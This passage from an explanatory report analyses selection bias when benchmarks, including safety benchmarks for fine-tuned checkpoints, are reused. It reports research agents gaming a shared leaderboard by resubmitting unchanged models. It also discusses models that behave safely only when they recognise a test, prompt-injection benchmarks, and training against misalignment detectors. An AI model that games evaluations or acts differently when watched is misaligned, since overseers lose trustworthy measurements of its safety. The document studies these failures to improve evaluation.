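Only VGG-11 and ResNet-18 change places in the ranking, and they were nearly tied. Yadav and Bottou explain why rankings stay reliable through more reuse of a test set than error rates do. Suppose one classifier gets 200 of 10,000 digits wrong, including 40 that a second gets right, and the second gets 170 wrong, including 10 that the first gets right. After a correction for multiple testing, we can still conclude at the 95 percent level that the second is better, even if this is one of 4,545 such comparisons. But after only 50 experiments,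 the corrected interval for the first classifier's error rate is 2 percent plus or minus 0.5 percentage points, which includes the second's 1.7 percent. Difficult digits cause errors in both classifiers, so much of the chance variation cancels in the comparison. The calculation assumes that researchers planned the comparisons in advance, so it doesn't fully cover an adaptive search.

### The rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets

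Most benchmarks have no spare items, so researchers have to collect new ones years later. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) did this for CIFAR-10 in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* and found that the accuracy of a wide range of deep learning models fell by 4 to 10 percentage points. In a larger 2019 study that also covered ImageNet, Recht and colleagues tested more models on 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images and found drops of 3 to 15 points.

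The researchers took new CIFAR-10 images from Tiny Images, the larger collection that was the source of the original dataset, and two of them labeled the images according to the original instructions. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same years as the originals and paid online workers to check the labels.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop | Original rank | New rank |
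|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 points | 27 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 points | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points | 64 | 64 |
| ImageNet, Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 points | 65 | 65 |

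A two-sample test would reject the null hypothesis for every model in this table, since even the smallest drop, 2.9 points, is about six standard errors. We therefore learn little about overfitting from the test result, and more from the pattern across the models.

If years of tuning had inflated the scores, the most recent models should have gained the most, since they came from the longest search. They would then lose much of their lead on new images, and some would fall behind older models. Recht and colleagues found instead that each point of accuracy gained on the original images corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images. The Fisher vector model, based on a method that was common before deep learning, lost about as much accuracy as the best network. Harder images explain this pattern more easily than selection does.

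Stable rankings are weaker evidence against a small selection bias. Suppose the models' true accuracies vary with standard deviation s and the luck in their scores has standard deviation e. Even without an adaptive search, a one-point difference between two models on the original items then predicts a difference of only s²/(s² + e²) points on new items of the same difficulty. The ImageNet models ranged from 21 to 83 percent on the original images, while the standard error of a score on 50,000 images is about 0.2 points, so this ratio is almost one. Luck could therefore add a few tenths of a point to every winner's score without visibly changing the line or the rankings.

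For the 20 checkpoints whose true rates vary as much as the noise, the ratio is one half. The team should therefore expect its rankings to change on new prompts, and such changes would not be evidence of a problem beyond chance.

Recht and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the argument. If reuse of the test set had inflated all the scores by roughly the same amount, the rankings would stay the same and the newer models would keep their lead. Testing for this would require new images known to come from the original source. The MNIST digits nearly meet that standard, and the score gaps there are small, but MNIST is a much easier task.

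### How noisy matching made the new images harder

When the researchers rebuilt ImageNet, they tried to match the difficulty of the original images by using each image's selection frequency, the share of online workers who agree that the image shows the object in its label. Choosing images with different frequencies changed the results considerably, even though every image came from the same candidate pool and had a correct label.

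| Rule for choosing the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the frequencies of the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Take images with a frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take the images with the highest frequencies | 93% | +2.1 points |

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the first set was not the fairest match to the original images. It had looked like the fairest because the originals had an average frequency of 71 percent in the same measurements. But only about ten workers had judged each image, so the measured frequencies were noisy, and choosing images by a noisy measurement creates its own selection bias.

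They explain the problem with two piles of coins. Every coin in the first pile always lands heads, while the coins in the second are fair. Someone flips each fair coin ten times and keeps those that land heads every time, about one in a thousand. The kept coins match the first pile on those ten flips, but they will land heads only half the time in later flips. The Flickr candidates resemble the second pile. Most of them were worse examples of their label than the ImageNet photographs, which had already passed a similar check. A candidate with a high measured frequency was therefore often a mediocre image that had received generous judgments.

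Engstrom and colleagues describe the effect with a simple model in which the matched set mixes images like the originals with images like the unfiltered candidates. With their example settings, images like the unfiltered candidates make up 29 percent of the mixture when ten workers judge each image and 9 percent when 40 do. This share reaches zero only with an unlimited number of workers.

To measure the real effect, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each image again. The average frequency was 85.2 percent for the original images and 80.7 percent for the new ones, which had been two points ahead in the earlier judgments. These workers were more reliable than the earlier ones, which may explain why both figures rose. But the bias also appears in the original judgments. When the researchers repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew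 from 12 to 14 points.

They then estimated how accurate the models would be on new images whose true frequencies matched those of the originals.

| Method | Remaining drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 points |
| Reweighting by the frequencies from 40 workers | 5.7 points |
| The same with a jackknife correction for the remaining noise | 4.6 points |
| Statistical model of the true frequencies | 3.6 ± 1.5 points |

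The jackknife recomputes an estimate with each observation left out in turn and uses the changes to calculate the estimate's bias. The last method depends on assumptions about the shape of the frequency distribution, but Engstrom and colleagues got similar results when they varied the model's complexity. By their best estimate, noise in the matching caused about 8 of the 11.7 points.

The correction also weakens one argument against overfitting, that the better models increase their lead on the new images. After the correction, a point gained on the original images corresponds to 1.01 ± 0.09 points on the new ones, so the lead no longer clearly grows. It doesn't clearly shrink either, and severe overfitting remains unlikely.

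Engstrom and colleagues can't divide the remaining 3.6 points between overfitting and distribution shift. They suggest that some of those points come from differences between workers that their model leaves out. The standards for a correct label may also have changed over the years, in which case the original images have passed both the old and new standards, while the replacements have passed only the new one.

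A team that writes new safety prompts can make the same mistake. Suppose it asks three people to rate the difficulty of 1,000 draft prompts and keeps the 300 whose average ratings match the old benchmark. If the drafts are easier on average, many of the prompts it keeps will be easy ones that happened to be rated too high. The checkpoint would then do well on the new set, and the team could miss real overfitting. New ratings from different people, collected after the matching, would show that the selected prompts are easier than the old ones. The team can avoid matching by setting aside a random part of the original prompts before the search begins.

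### GSM1k and language models

For language models, the closest equivalent to the ImageNet study is GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write the problems without help from a language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one with a set number of steps. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed all the checks, which included a second person solving each problem independently. The researchers then dropped 170 of these so that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.

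They tested the match in three ways:

- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.
- People working for 15 minutes solved 4.4 new problems on average and 4.1 from GSM8K.
- Two older language models, trained on data from before GSM8K existed, did about equally well on both sets.

The second check involved only 14 people, so it could have missed a moderate difference in difficulty. But it gives no sign that the new problems are harder, and Zhang and colleagues think they may be slightly easier.

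The largest drop in accuracy from GSM8K to GSM1k was 8 percentage points. For a model scoring near 75 percent, the difference between the two sets has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so 8 points is much more than sampling noise would usually produce. Luck probably exaggerates this drop somewhat, though, because it is the largest of many. If 35 models had not overfitted at all and their errors were independent, the largest drop among them would still average about 3.6 points.

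Only some models lost accuracy on the new problems, whereas every model did on ImageNet. Almost all Phi and Mistral models did worse, but the leading models of the time showed little or no drop, and some Claude models scored higher. Harder problems can't easily explain why some models lost accuracy and equally good ones did not. The cause must be how developers trained or selected particular models.

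Contamination is one possible explanation for the drops. The researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test problems, since models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the most overfitted models assigned the problems a fairly low probability. The Llemma models assigned them high probabilities and showed hardly any drop, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data.

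Zhang and colleagues conclude that contamination is probably not the whole explanation. They suggest that developers may also have collected training data similar to the benchmark, or chosen their final checkpoints by benchmark score. They could not test the second possibility, which would require the scores of the discarded checkpoints. As with the three leaderboard models in the ConStat study, luck in choosing among fixed candidates is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

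Models that overfit could still solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points on the new problems but solved more than half of them. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a noticeable drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently capable model can solve new problems of this kind even if it has seen the old ones. They think this is more likely than that Mistral's developers protected only their largest model from contamination. If they are right, a small gap on new items doesn't prove that the benchmark was absent from the training data.

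These results cover models available by July 2024. The researchers initially withheld GSM1k to keep it out of training data, but they promised to publish it by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95 percent. A model trained after publication may have both GSM1k and GSM8K in its training data, so its two scores could agree even though both are too high.

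## Using the tests when safety evaluations choose between fine-tuned models

The studies of new items tested models chosen for their accuracy on images, digits or arithmetic, whereas the team in the running example chose its checkpoint for a low violation rate. No published study seems to have applied these tests to checkpoints chosen that way, so the calculations below for the 20 checkpoints are inferences from how the tests work. The evidence on how safety scores behave after fine-tuning is better, and one recent project checked its winners on evaluations it had not used in its search.

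### How much safety scores vary

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much a safety score varies when nothing important changes. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two harmless instruction sets, Alpaca and Dolly. They trained each combination with five random seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. These runs, and others on answers that Llama had written itself, produced 150 checkpoints. Each checkpoint responded to the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, ten in each of 44 categories, and a judge model recorded the share of requests the checkpoint fulfilled.

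In the most extreme case, Llama models that differed only in their seed fulfilled between 73 and 82 percent of the requests after four passes through Dolly. A developer who kept the best seed would report 73 percent, and someone who repeated the training could get 82. Part of this gap comes from random variation in the replies, because the models ran at a temperature of 0.7, which made their choice of words partly random. At a rate near 78 percent, a score on 440 prompts has a standard error of about 2 points. The highest and lowest of five equally good models could then differ by 4 or 5 points on average, and the 9-point gap here was the widest of many. But scores also differed between seeds at temperature 0, where sampling adds no randomness, so training contributes to the variation.

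Fraser and colleagues also ran each of these models five times. Scores generally varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals. One Llama checkpoint refused to write insults about Asian students in one run and wrote xenophobic abuse in another. Running a winning checkpoint again may therefore show that its score owed a good deal to chance variation between runs.

An experiment with GPT-4o-mini shows how a score matrix can end up with gaps. OpenAI flagged the researchers' account for political campaigning, probably because of one SORRY-Bench category, and they finished the experiment without that category's ten prompts. A team in this position should compare all its checkpoints on the remaining 430 prompts. Otherwise, some checkpoints will win resamples because they were never tested on the missing category.

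### When the benchmark or the judge changes the winner

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four models on five data sets, with four settings and five passes for each combination. They tested the checkpoints on 1,840 harmful prompts from four sources. After training on the GSM8K arithmetic problems, Llama-8B gave harmful replies much less often than the original model on prompts from SORRY-Bench, but more often on prompts from BeaverTails-Intent. A team with only one of these benchmarks could not learn from any amount of resampling that the other gives the opposite result.

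The choice of judge can also reverse the ranking of checkpoints. For Llama-1B trained on Alpaca, the rate of harmful replies according to Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, fell between the first and fifth passes over the training data, while the share of requests fulfilled according to the SORRY-Bench judge rose overall. A late checkpoint therefore looks safer under Llama Guard, but an early one looks safer under the SORRY-Bench judge.

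Their study also includes a search much like the team's. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small additional matrices, and SafeLoRA adjusts the result to preserve safe behavior. The next table gives the percentage of harmful replies from Llama-8B. The first two columns use each method's most accurate checkpoint. The last column uses the SafeLoRA checkpoint with the fewest harmful replies, apparently chosen from 20 checkpoints (four settings times five passes). The score in that column is the same one used to choose the checkpoint.

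| Training data | LoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, least harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6.93% | 3.18% | 2.50% |
| Science10k | 3.62% | 6.72% | 3.29% |
| ARC | 6.51% | 5.17% | 1.75% |
| BoolQ | 7.78% | 10.02% | 7.11% |

The last column makes SafeLoRA look safer than LoRA on all four data sets. When checkpoints are chosen by accuracy for both methods, SafeLoRA is safer on two and less safe on the other two. Luck may explain some of the difference between the last two columns. With 1,840 prompts and a true rate near 3 percent, the lowest measured rate among 20 equally safe, independent checkpoints would be about 0.8 points below the true rate, enough to explain the 0.68-point gap for GSM8K. The other three gaps are about 3 points, too large for luck alone, so the least harmful checkpoints there were probably safer by this judge's standard.

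### When the winner has no violations

Suppose the winning checkpoint has no violations in 300 prompts. If the team had named it in advance, the 95 percent upper limit on its true rate would be the rate p at which 300 clean replies have a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1.0 percent.

With 20 checkpoints, the chance that at least one is clean is at most 20 times the chance for a single checkpoint. Solving 20 × (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 then gives an upper limit of 2.0 percent. This calculation requires only that the number of checkpoints be fixed in advance, and it holds however similar their errors are.

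The allowance matters because a search can easily find a checkpoint with no violations by chance. If all 20 checkpoints violate the policy on 1 percent of prompts and their errors are independent, 63 percent of searches find at least one such checkpoint.

Resampling doesn't reveal overfitting when the winning checkpoint has no violations in the evaluation. Every bootstrap sample of its results also contains zero violations, so the bootstrap interval has no width, and BBC-CV can also estimate a violation rate of zero. In the splits used for PBO, no other checkpoint can rank above the winner. The Reality Check may show that the winner is better than the base model, but not how far the winner's true violation rate is from zero.

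A new set of 300 prompts can reveal violations, but it gives the test little power. If the old set had no violations, the new one must have at least five for an exact one-sided test to be significant. A checkpoint with a true violation rate of 1 percent produces five or more only 18 percent of the time. It produces at least one 95 percent of the time, so the team will usually learn that the true rate isn't zero.

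### Prompts made from templates

Safety benchmarks often contain many versions of a few requests. Suppose the team made its 300 prompts from 30 templates, ten from each, and that results within a template have a correlation of 0.3. At a violation rate of 10 percent, this means that when a checkpoint fails on one prompt, it fails on another from the same template 37 percent of the time. For groups of m prompts with a correlation of ρ, the effective number of prompts is

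n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 81.

The standard error of a checkpoint's score is then 3.3 points instead of 1.7. If the 20 checkpoints are equally good and fail on unrelated templates, the selection bias rises from about 3 points to between 5 and 6.

Resampling single prompts would detect only about a third of this bias, by a normal approximation. When BBC-CV leaves out a prompt, it still draws about six of the nine other prompts from the same template, so a checkpoint that did well on that template by luck scores too high in both selection and testing. The team should therefore draw whole templates with replacement, which leaves about 11 of the 30 templates for testing in each round.

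Finding no violations is also weaker evidence of safety when prompts share templates. In the extreme case, where all ten prompts in a template always give the same result, no violations in 300 prompts is equivalent to none in 30. The upper limit on the true violation rate, before adjusting for selection, then rises from 1.0 to 9.5 percent.

### Mistakes the judge makes every time

A judge's consistent mistakes are part of the score matrix, so every resample repeats them. These mistakes can be frequent compared with the rates that teams want to measure. The SORRY-Bench judge agrees with human labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, a score that corrects for chance agreement. If half of the labels were violations, the judge and the human labels would disagree on about one reply in ten. That is tolerable when models fulfill three quarters of the requests, but it could obscure a violation rate of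 3 percent.

The errors can also make a model look less safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models trained to answer multiple-choice questions sometimes replied to harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard labeled many of those replies unsafe. One such model, Qwen-4B trained on ARC science questions, had a harmful rate of 48.74 percent, up from 27.01 percent before training, but a high rate of this kind reflects the model's incoherence more than its danger.

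Selection makes the problem worse when the judge misses a larger share of violations in some checkpoints than in others. Suppose all 20 checkpoints have a true violation rate of 10 percent. The judge misses 30 percent of violations on average, but checkpoints phrase their harmful replies differently, so this share varies between them with a standard deviation of 10 points. The judged rates then vary around 7 percent with a standard deviation of 1 point, even before sampling noise. With 300 prompts and independent errors, the checkpoint with the lowest judged rate scores about 3.7 percent on average.

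Removing the selection bias completely would raise that figure to 6.0 percent, the rate the same judge would report on new prompts. The remaining 4 points come from the judge's mistakes, including its extra leniency towards the winner. Finding these mistakes requires independently checking a sample of replies, including some the judge passed.

### The 20 checkpoints under each test

Two hypothetical searches each compare 20 checkpoints on 300 separate prompts, with independent errors and an accurate judge. In the first, all 20 checkpoints have a true violation rate of 10 percent. In the second, one has a true rate of 5 percent and the other 19 have 10 percent. The second search selects the better checkpoint about nine times in ten.

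So that repeated runs can give different results, this example assumes that each 10 percent checkpoint fails half the time on 60 prompts, the 5 percent checkpoint fails half the time on 30, and neither kind fails on the rest. It also assumes that the base model has a true failure rate of 10 percent and that the checkpoints respond to what a prompt requests, not how it is worded. The table shows approximate averages over many repetitions of each search or, for the tests, the share of searches in which the result is significant at the 5 percent level.

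| Quantity or test | All 20 at 10% | One at 5%, 19 at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's score | 6.9% | 4.9% |
| Winner's true rate | 10% | 5.5% |
| Bootstrap of the winner alone | 6.9% | 4.9% |
| New replies to the same prompts | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| BBC-CV | 10% | 6.7% |
| SIREN at temperature 1, with new prompts | 10% | 9.7% |
| PBO | 50% | 19% |
| Shuffling scores within rows | Significant in 5% | Significant in over half |
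| Reality Check against the base model | Significant in 5% | Significant in about 25% |
| Rewritten prompts, with reference models | No excess change | No excess change |
| Violation rate on 300 new prompts | 10% | 5.5% |
| Two-sample test with those prompts | Significant in 34% | Significant in about 10% |
| Schmidt's test with those prompts | Almost never significant | Almost never significant |

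In the first search, BBC-CV and new prompts each remove the 3.1-point bias in the reported rate on average, while new replies to the same prompts remove only about half of it.

In the second search, choosing by score is clearly worthwhile, since a random pick would average a true rate of 9.75 percent. But the PBO of 19 percent would fail Bailey and colleagues' 5 percent threshold, and BBC-CV overstates the winner's rate by more than a percentage point. When the choice is based on the equivalent of 150 prompts, the better checkpoint is chosen only about two times in three. SIREN's 9.7 percent is close to the shortlist's average.

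The Reality Check misses the improvement about three times in four because it compares two noisy scores and also corrects for 20 attempts. Shuffling the scores within rows is more powerful here because it compares the winner with all the other checkpoints instead of a single base model. If the checkpoints and the base model tended to fail on the same prompts, much of the noise would cancel and the Reality Check would do better.

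A team sees only one result from each test, not these averages. The two-sample test will probably be nonsignificant in both searches, so a nonsignificant result does little to distinguish them.

### How automated alignment researchers were checked

The closest real example to the team's search is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 researched how to fine-tune small open models to reduce one fault at a time. The ten faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals).

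For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks and planned its next attempt. The agents shared a leaderboard, so the search was adaptive.

For each fault, Chen and colleagues kept one extra benchmark hidden from the agents. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten faults. They then picked the leading method with the best score on the hidden benchmark and tested it with Petri. In Petri, one model generates conversations meant to provoke bad behavior, and a judge rates the worst behavior that results. They note that the hidden benchmark served as a validation set for this choice and that Petri was the test. The chosen methods beat the untrained model in almost every comparison.

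These checks compare the winner with the untrained model, so they are good evidence that the methods help. They don't measure selection bias, which would require comparing the winner with the score that got it selected. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best score among roughly 150 methods is biased upwards, but they don't estimate the bias. Their benchmarks average about 200 test examples. On one benchmark of that size, with accuracy near 50 percent, the best of 150 equally good, independent methods would score about 9 points above its true accuracy. The real bias is probably smaller, since many of the methods were similar and the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once.

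They also write that an agent never sees the test examples, "so it cannot overfit a benchmark". This claim is too strong, because the majority-vote attack that Blum and Hardt describe overfits using only overall scores. The agents' methods were less crude, but they also used earlier scores to decide what to build.

A further experiment shows a different failure, in which gains on one benchmark largely did not carry over to others. Chen and colleagues had one group of agents reduce prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing, using the score on a single benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9 percent of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it widened the gap by 11.9 percent on one and closed 2.0 percent of it on the other. Three larger groups worked on jailbreaks, each with a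 different single benchmark, and scored 453 methods in all. Each group improved the score on its own benchmark, but on three others the winning methods' average change was within 3 percentage points of zero.

Luck in choosing the winner can't explain an improvement as large as 70.9 percent of the gap. The method probably taught the model something real about that benchmark's style of prompt. BBC-CV would therefore detect little bias, and the model would probably score about as well on new prompts from the same source. The failure appears only on benchmarks from other sources, so the problem is what the original benchmark measures.

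Chen and colleagues also looked further down two leaderboards. Petri gives ratings from 1 to 10, with lower ratings safer.

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all of the improvement comes between the bottom and the middle. The benchmarks may have a ceiling, small models may not be able to become much safer, or the returns may be steady on a logarithmic scale. Selection could also mean that luck accounts for part of the lead at the top. Four methods per fault are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

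Some agents exploited the noise by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a better score. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, and 26 of those cases were such reruns. One rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard. Each rerun counts as another candidate because it is another chance to score well by luck, so a log of only distinct models would undercount the candidates.

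In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best of more than 50 attempts reached an alignment score of 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model. Petri scores guided this search, so the 65 percent was itself selected for being the highest.

### Public and hidden prompts in AILuminate

MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, is better placed than most organizations to measure overfitting to safety prompts. For its AILuminate safety benchmark, it collected more than twice as many prompts as it needed and split them into a public practice test and a hidden official test, each with about 12,000 prompts per language. It says that the hidden prompts help prevent overfitting.

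If the split was random, the two sets come from the same source, and a model that does better on the public prompts must have done so through chance, overfitting or training on those prompts. The comparison would also be unusually sensitive. If the violation rate is 3 percent and the prompts are independent, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of 0.22 percentage points, and a one-sided test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.55 points. That chance would be lower if prompts shared a template or a supplier.

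It is unclear whether MLCommons has made this comparison. Its descriptions of the benchmark explain the split but don't report any model's scores on both sets. MLCommons' *Continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) describes plans to refresh the prompts and calls for measures of whether they are diverse enough to resist overfitting, but these wouldn't measure how much overfitting has occurred. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced that it was testing a Gemini model on confidential benchmarks with MLCommons and others. Such a test prevents the developer from tuning on the prompts, but estimating the effect of tuning still requires a comparable public set.

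### Choosing with a detector and training against it

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a 2025 post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that choosing between models by a safety test is much less risky than training a model to pass it. In its example, a developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one with the goals its developers intended, and each idea works 10 percent of the time. A test passes 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones.

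If the developer trains directly against the test, misaligned models may learn to pass it, which would leave the chance that a passing model is aligned near 10 percent. If the developer instead discards every model that fails and tries another random idea, the models that pass are a random sample of all the models that would pass. Of every 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass, so a passing model has a 50 percent chance of being aligned.

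The arithmetic is correct, and if each idea succeeds or fails independently, the chance is still 50 percent after any number of failures. A commenter objected that the ideas probably aren't independent, because many will work if alignment is easy and almost none will if it is hard. As an extreme example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that every idea works and a 90 percent chance that none does. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is still 50 percent. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance is 10 percent, and if the third is the first to pass, it is about 1 percent. A developer who keeps trying until something passes gets an aligned model only 10 percent of the time, the same as without the test. The number of discarded models therefore matters as much here as it does for selection bias.

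The post acknowledges that real searches use earlier scores to choose what to try next, but says overfitting to validation data is far less of a problem in practice. The Kaggle and ImageNet results support this for accuracy on large test sets. The single-benchmark experiments by Chen and colleagues are less reassuring. Their agents couldn't train on benchmark data and used the benchmark only for its scores, yet the resulting methods improved almost nothing beyond that benchmark. When the agents had to improve several different benchmarks, the gains carried over to the hidden benchmark.

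The post also accepts that a weak test helps little when aligned models are rare. If 1 percent of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, a passing model has a 2 percent chance of being aligned. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, disputes the sharp division between training and validation. It points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many imperfect measures of alignment, and argues that some of these are more useful in training and others when held back for validation.

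The evidence favors a limited version of the original claim. Using a test to choose between models usually puts less optimization pressure on the test than training against it does. This advantage shrinks as the search becomes longer and more adaptive, and choosing this way doesn't help with faults the test can't detect.

### Models that recognize tests

A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test has a fault of this kind. The following argument is an inference from how the tests work. Suppose two checkpoints violate the policy on 20 percent of the harmful requests they do not recognize as tests, and on none of those they do. The first recognizes 80 percent of the benchmark's prompts as tests, and the second recognizes 99 percent.

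| | Recognizes 80% of the prompts | Recognizes 99% of the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate on the benchmark | 4% | 0.2% |
| Violation rate on new prompts in the same style | 4% | 0.2% |
| Violation rate in use, if it recognizes nothing | 20% | 20% |

The team would choose the second checkpoint. Running it again gives the same result because the prompts still look like tests. In BBC-CV and PBO, it wins on almost any subset of the prompts, and in the Reality Check it beats the base model. Rewriting the prompts reveals the problem only if it happens to remove whatever gives the test away. New prompts from the same source don't help either, because the low score is accurate for that source. Resampling detects differences that disappear when the sample changes, but the checkpoint's advantage is a real, repeatable difference in behavior.

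Selection can therefore favor models that recognize evaluations, even if nobody trains them to. Chen and colleagues guarded against this in their runs on larger models, including the early version of Claude Opus 4.8, by rejecting any method that made a model more aware of being evaluated. This requires a reliable measure of that awareness.

A model might recognize only particular published prompts. Aithos Foundation's *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots* reports unusual failures centered on prompts that researchers had published for evaluation, even though the data set carried a marker meant to keep it out of training data. The cause is unknown. Rewritten or unpublished prompts could reveal a reaction tied to exact wording, but a model that recognizes the general style of safety tests would pass those too.

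*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns more broadly that convincing research can contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers wrongly confident that a model is aligned. A checkpoint that recognizes when it is being tested could cause such an error in a safety evaluation even without selection bias. To find the error, the team would need evidence of how the checkpoint behaves when it takes a request to be real.

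## Responding to the result and testing again

In the earlier example, the team's checkpoint had 18 violations in 300 new prompts, twice its winning score, and the two-sample test rejected the null hypothesis. The team now has to decide what to report, whether to keep the checkpoint and how to test the next one.

### After a significant result

The team first has the judge rescore the saved replies from the selection run, since this is the easiest check. If the judge now finds 15 violations instead of the original 9, its software or settings have probably changed, and selection didn't cause most of the gap. Next, the team scores the discarded checkpoints on the new prompts. If the average violation rate over all 20 checkpoints rises from 5 to 8 percent, harder prompts can explain the selected checkpoint's extra 3 points.

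If neither check explains the gap, the team should report 6 percent as the violation rate, with its 95 percent interval of 3.3 to 8.7 percent, and give 3 percent only as the winning score from the selection. A team with no new prompts can report the BBC-CV estimate and its interval, but should state that neither accounts for an adaptive search.

A second set of new prompts is worth collecting if the team ran several tests. Three independent tests at the 5 percent level have a 14 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. A team that reports only the significant one has selected its result much as it selected its checkpoint.

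An inflated score doesn't mean that the team chose the wrong checkpoint. Suppose the runner-up had 10 violations on the old prompts and has 13 on the new ones. Over all 600 prompts, the winner has 27 violations and the runner-up 23. If the two checkpoints disagree on 28 of those prompts, the difference of four violations has a standard error of about five, so the team has little reason to switch. If it switches anyway, it has used the new prompts to choose, and the runner-up's 13 violations on them are no longer an unbiased estimate. If the team picked the best of five independent checkpoints on 300 new prompts, and all five had a true violation rate of 10 percent, the chosen checkpoint's measured rate would again be too low, by about 2 percentage points on average.

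### After a nonsignificant result

The team should state the smallest bias that its test could reliably have detected. With 9 violations on the old prompts and 300 new prompts, the test has an 80 percent chance of a significant result only if the true rate is at least 7.1 percent, which would mean the benchmark understated the rate by 4.1 points. A nonsignificant result is therefore reasonably good evidence against a large bias but weak evidence against a bias of 2 or 3 points.

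The interval is still a better basis for a decision than the significance test. If the checkpoint has 12 violations on the 300 new prompts, the result isn't significant, but the 95 percent interval extends to 6.2 percent, so a team with a 5 percent limit can't claim to have met it.

Collecting more prompts and testing again raises the chance of a false alarm, because an ordinary test allows for only one look at the data. If the team runs a two-sided 5 percent test on the accumulated data after each of five equal batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 percent.

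### When the test becomes part of the search

A worse problem arises if the team keeps searching until a winner passes. Suppose the team repeats the search with 20 equally good checkpoints at 10 percent, where the two-sample test detects the bias 34 percent of the time, and trains 20 new checkpoints whenever the winner fails. About 66 percent of teams pass at the first attempt and 96 percent by the third. Among the winners that pass, the gap between the old and new scores averages about 2 points, but their true rate is still about 2.9 points above the benchmark score. The score on the new prompts is now too low as well, because the team has used them as validation data.

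The same happens if the team keeps candidates because they have a low PBO or a small drop on rewritten prompts. Automated searches make this easy to do by accident, since a program can run the test after every candidate.

Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, studied a search that applies its own correction as it runs. As in the earlier study of trading strategies designed by language models, a program tested each strategy on past prices, and the model used the results to propose the next. A strategy counted as a discovery only if its Sharpe ratio was the best so far and exceeded a bar:

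bar = standard deviation of the scores so far × K(N).

K(N) is approximately the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, so the bar is an estimate of the best score that luck alone would produce. When the search ended, the program compared the best strategy's score with the final bar and reported no discovery if the score fell short.

The study ran 53 searches of up to 100 candidates each, using GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5. All 16 searches without the bar reported a strategy, while 36 of the 37 with it reported no discovery. In later years, the 95 percent interval for every selected strategy's Sharpe ratio included zero, even for the one that cleared the bar. Gençay takes that single success as a sign that the bar can distinguish between strategies. This is weak evidence, because the experiment included no strategy known to be good, and a bar that rejected everything would have had nearly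 the same record.

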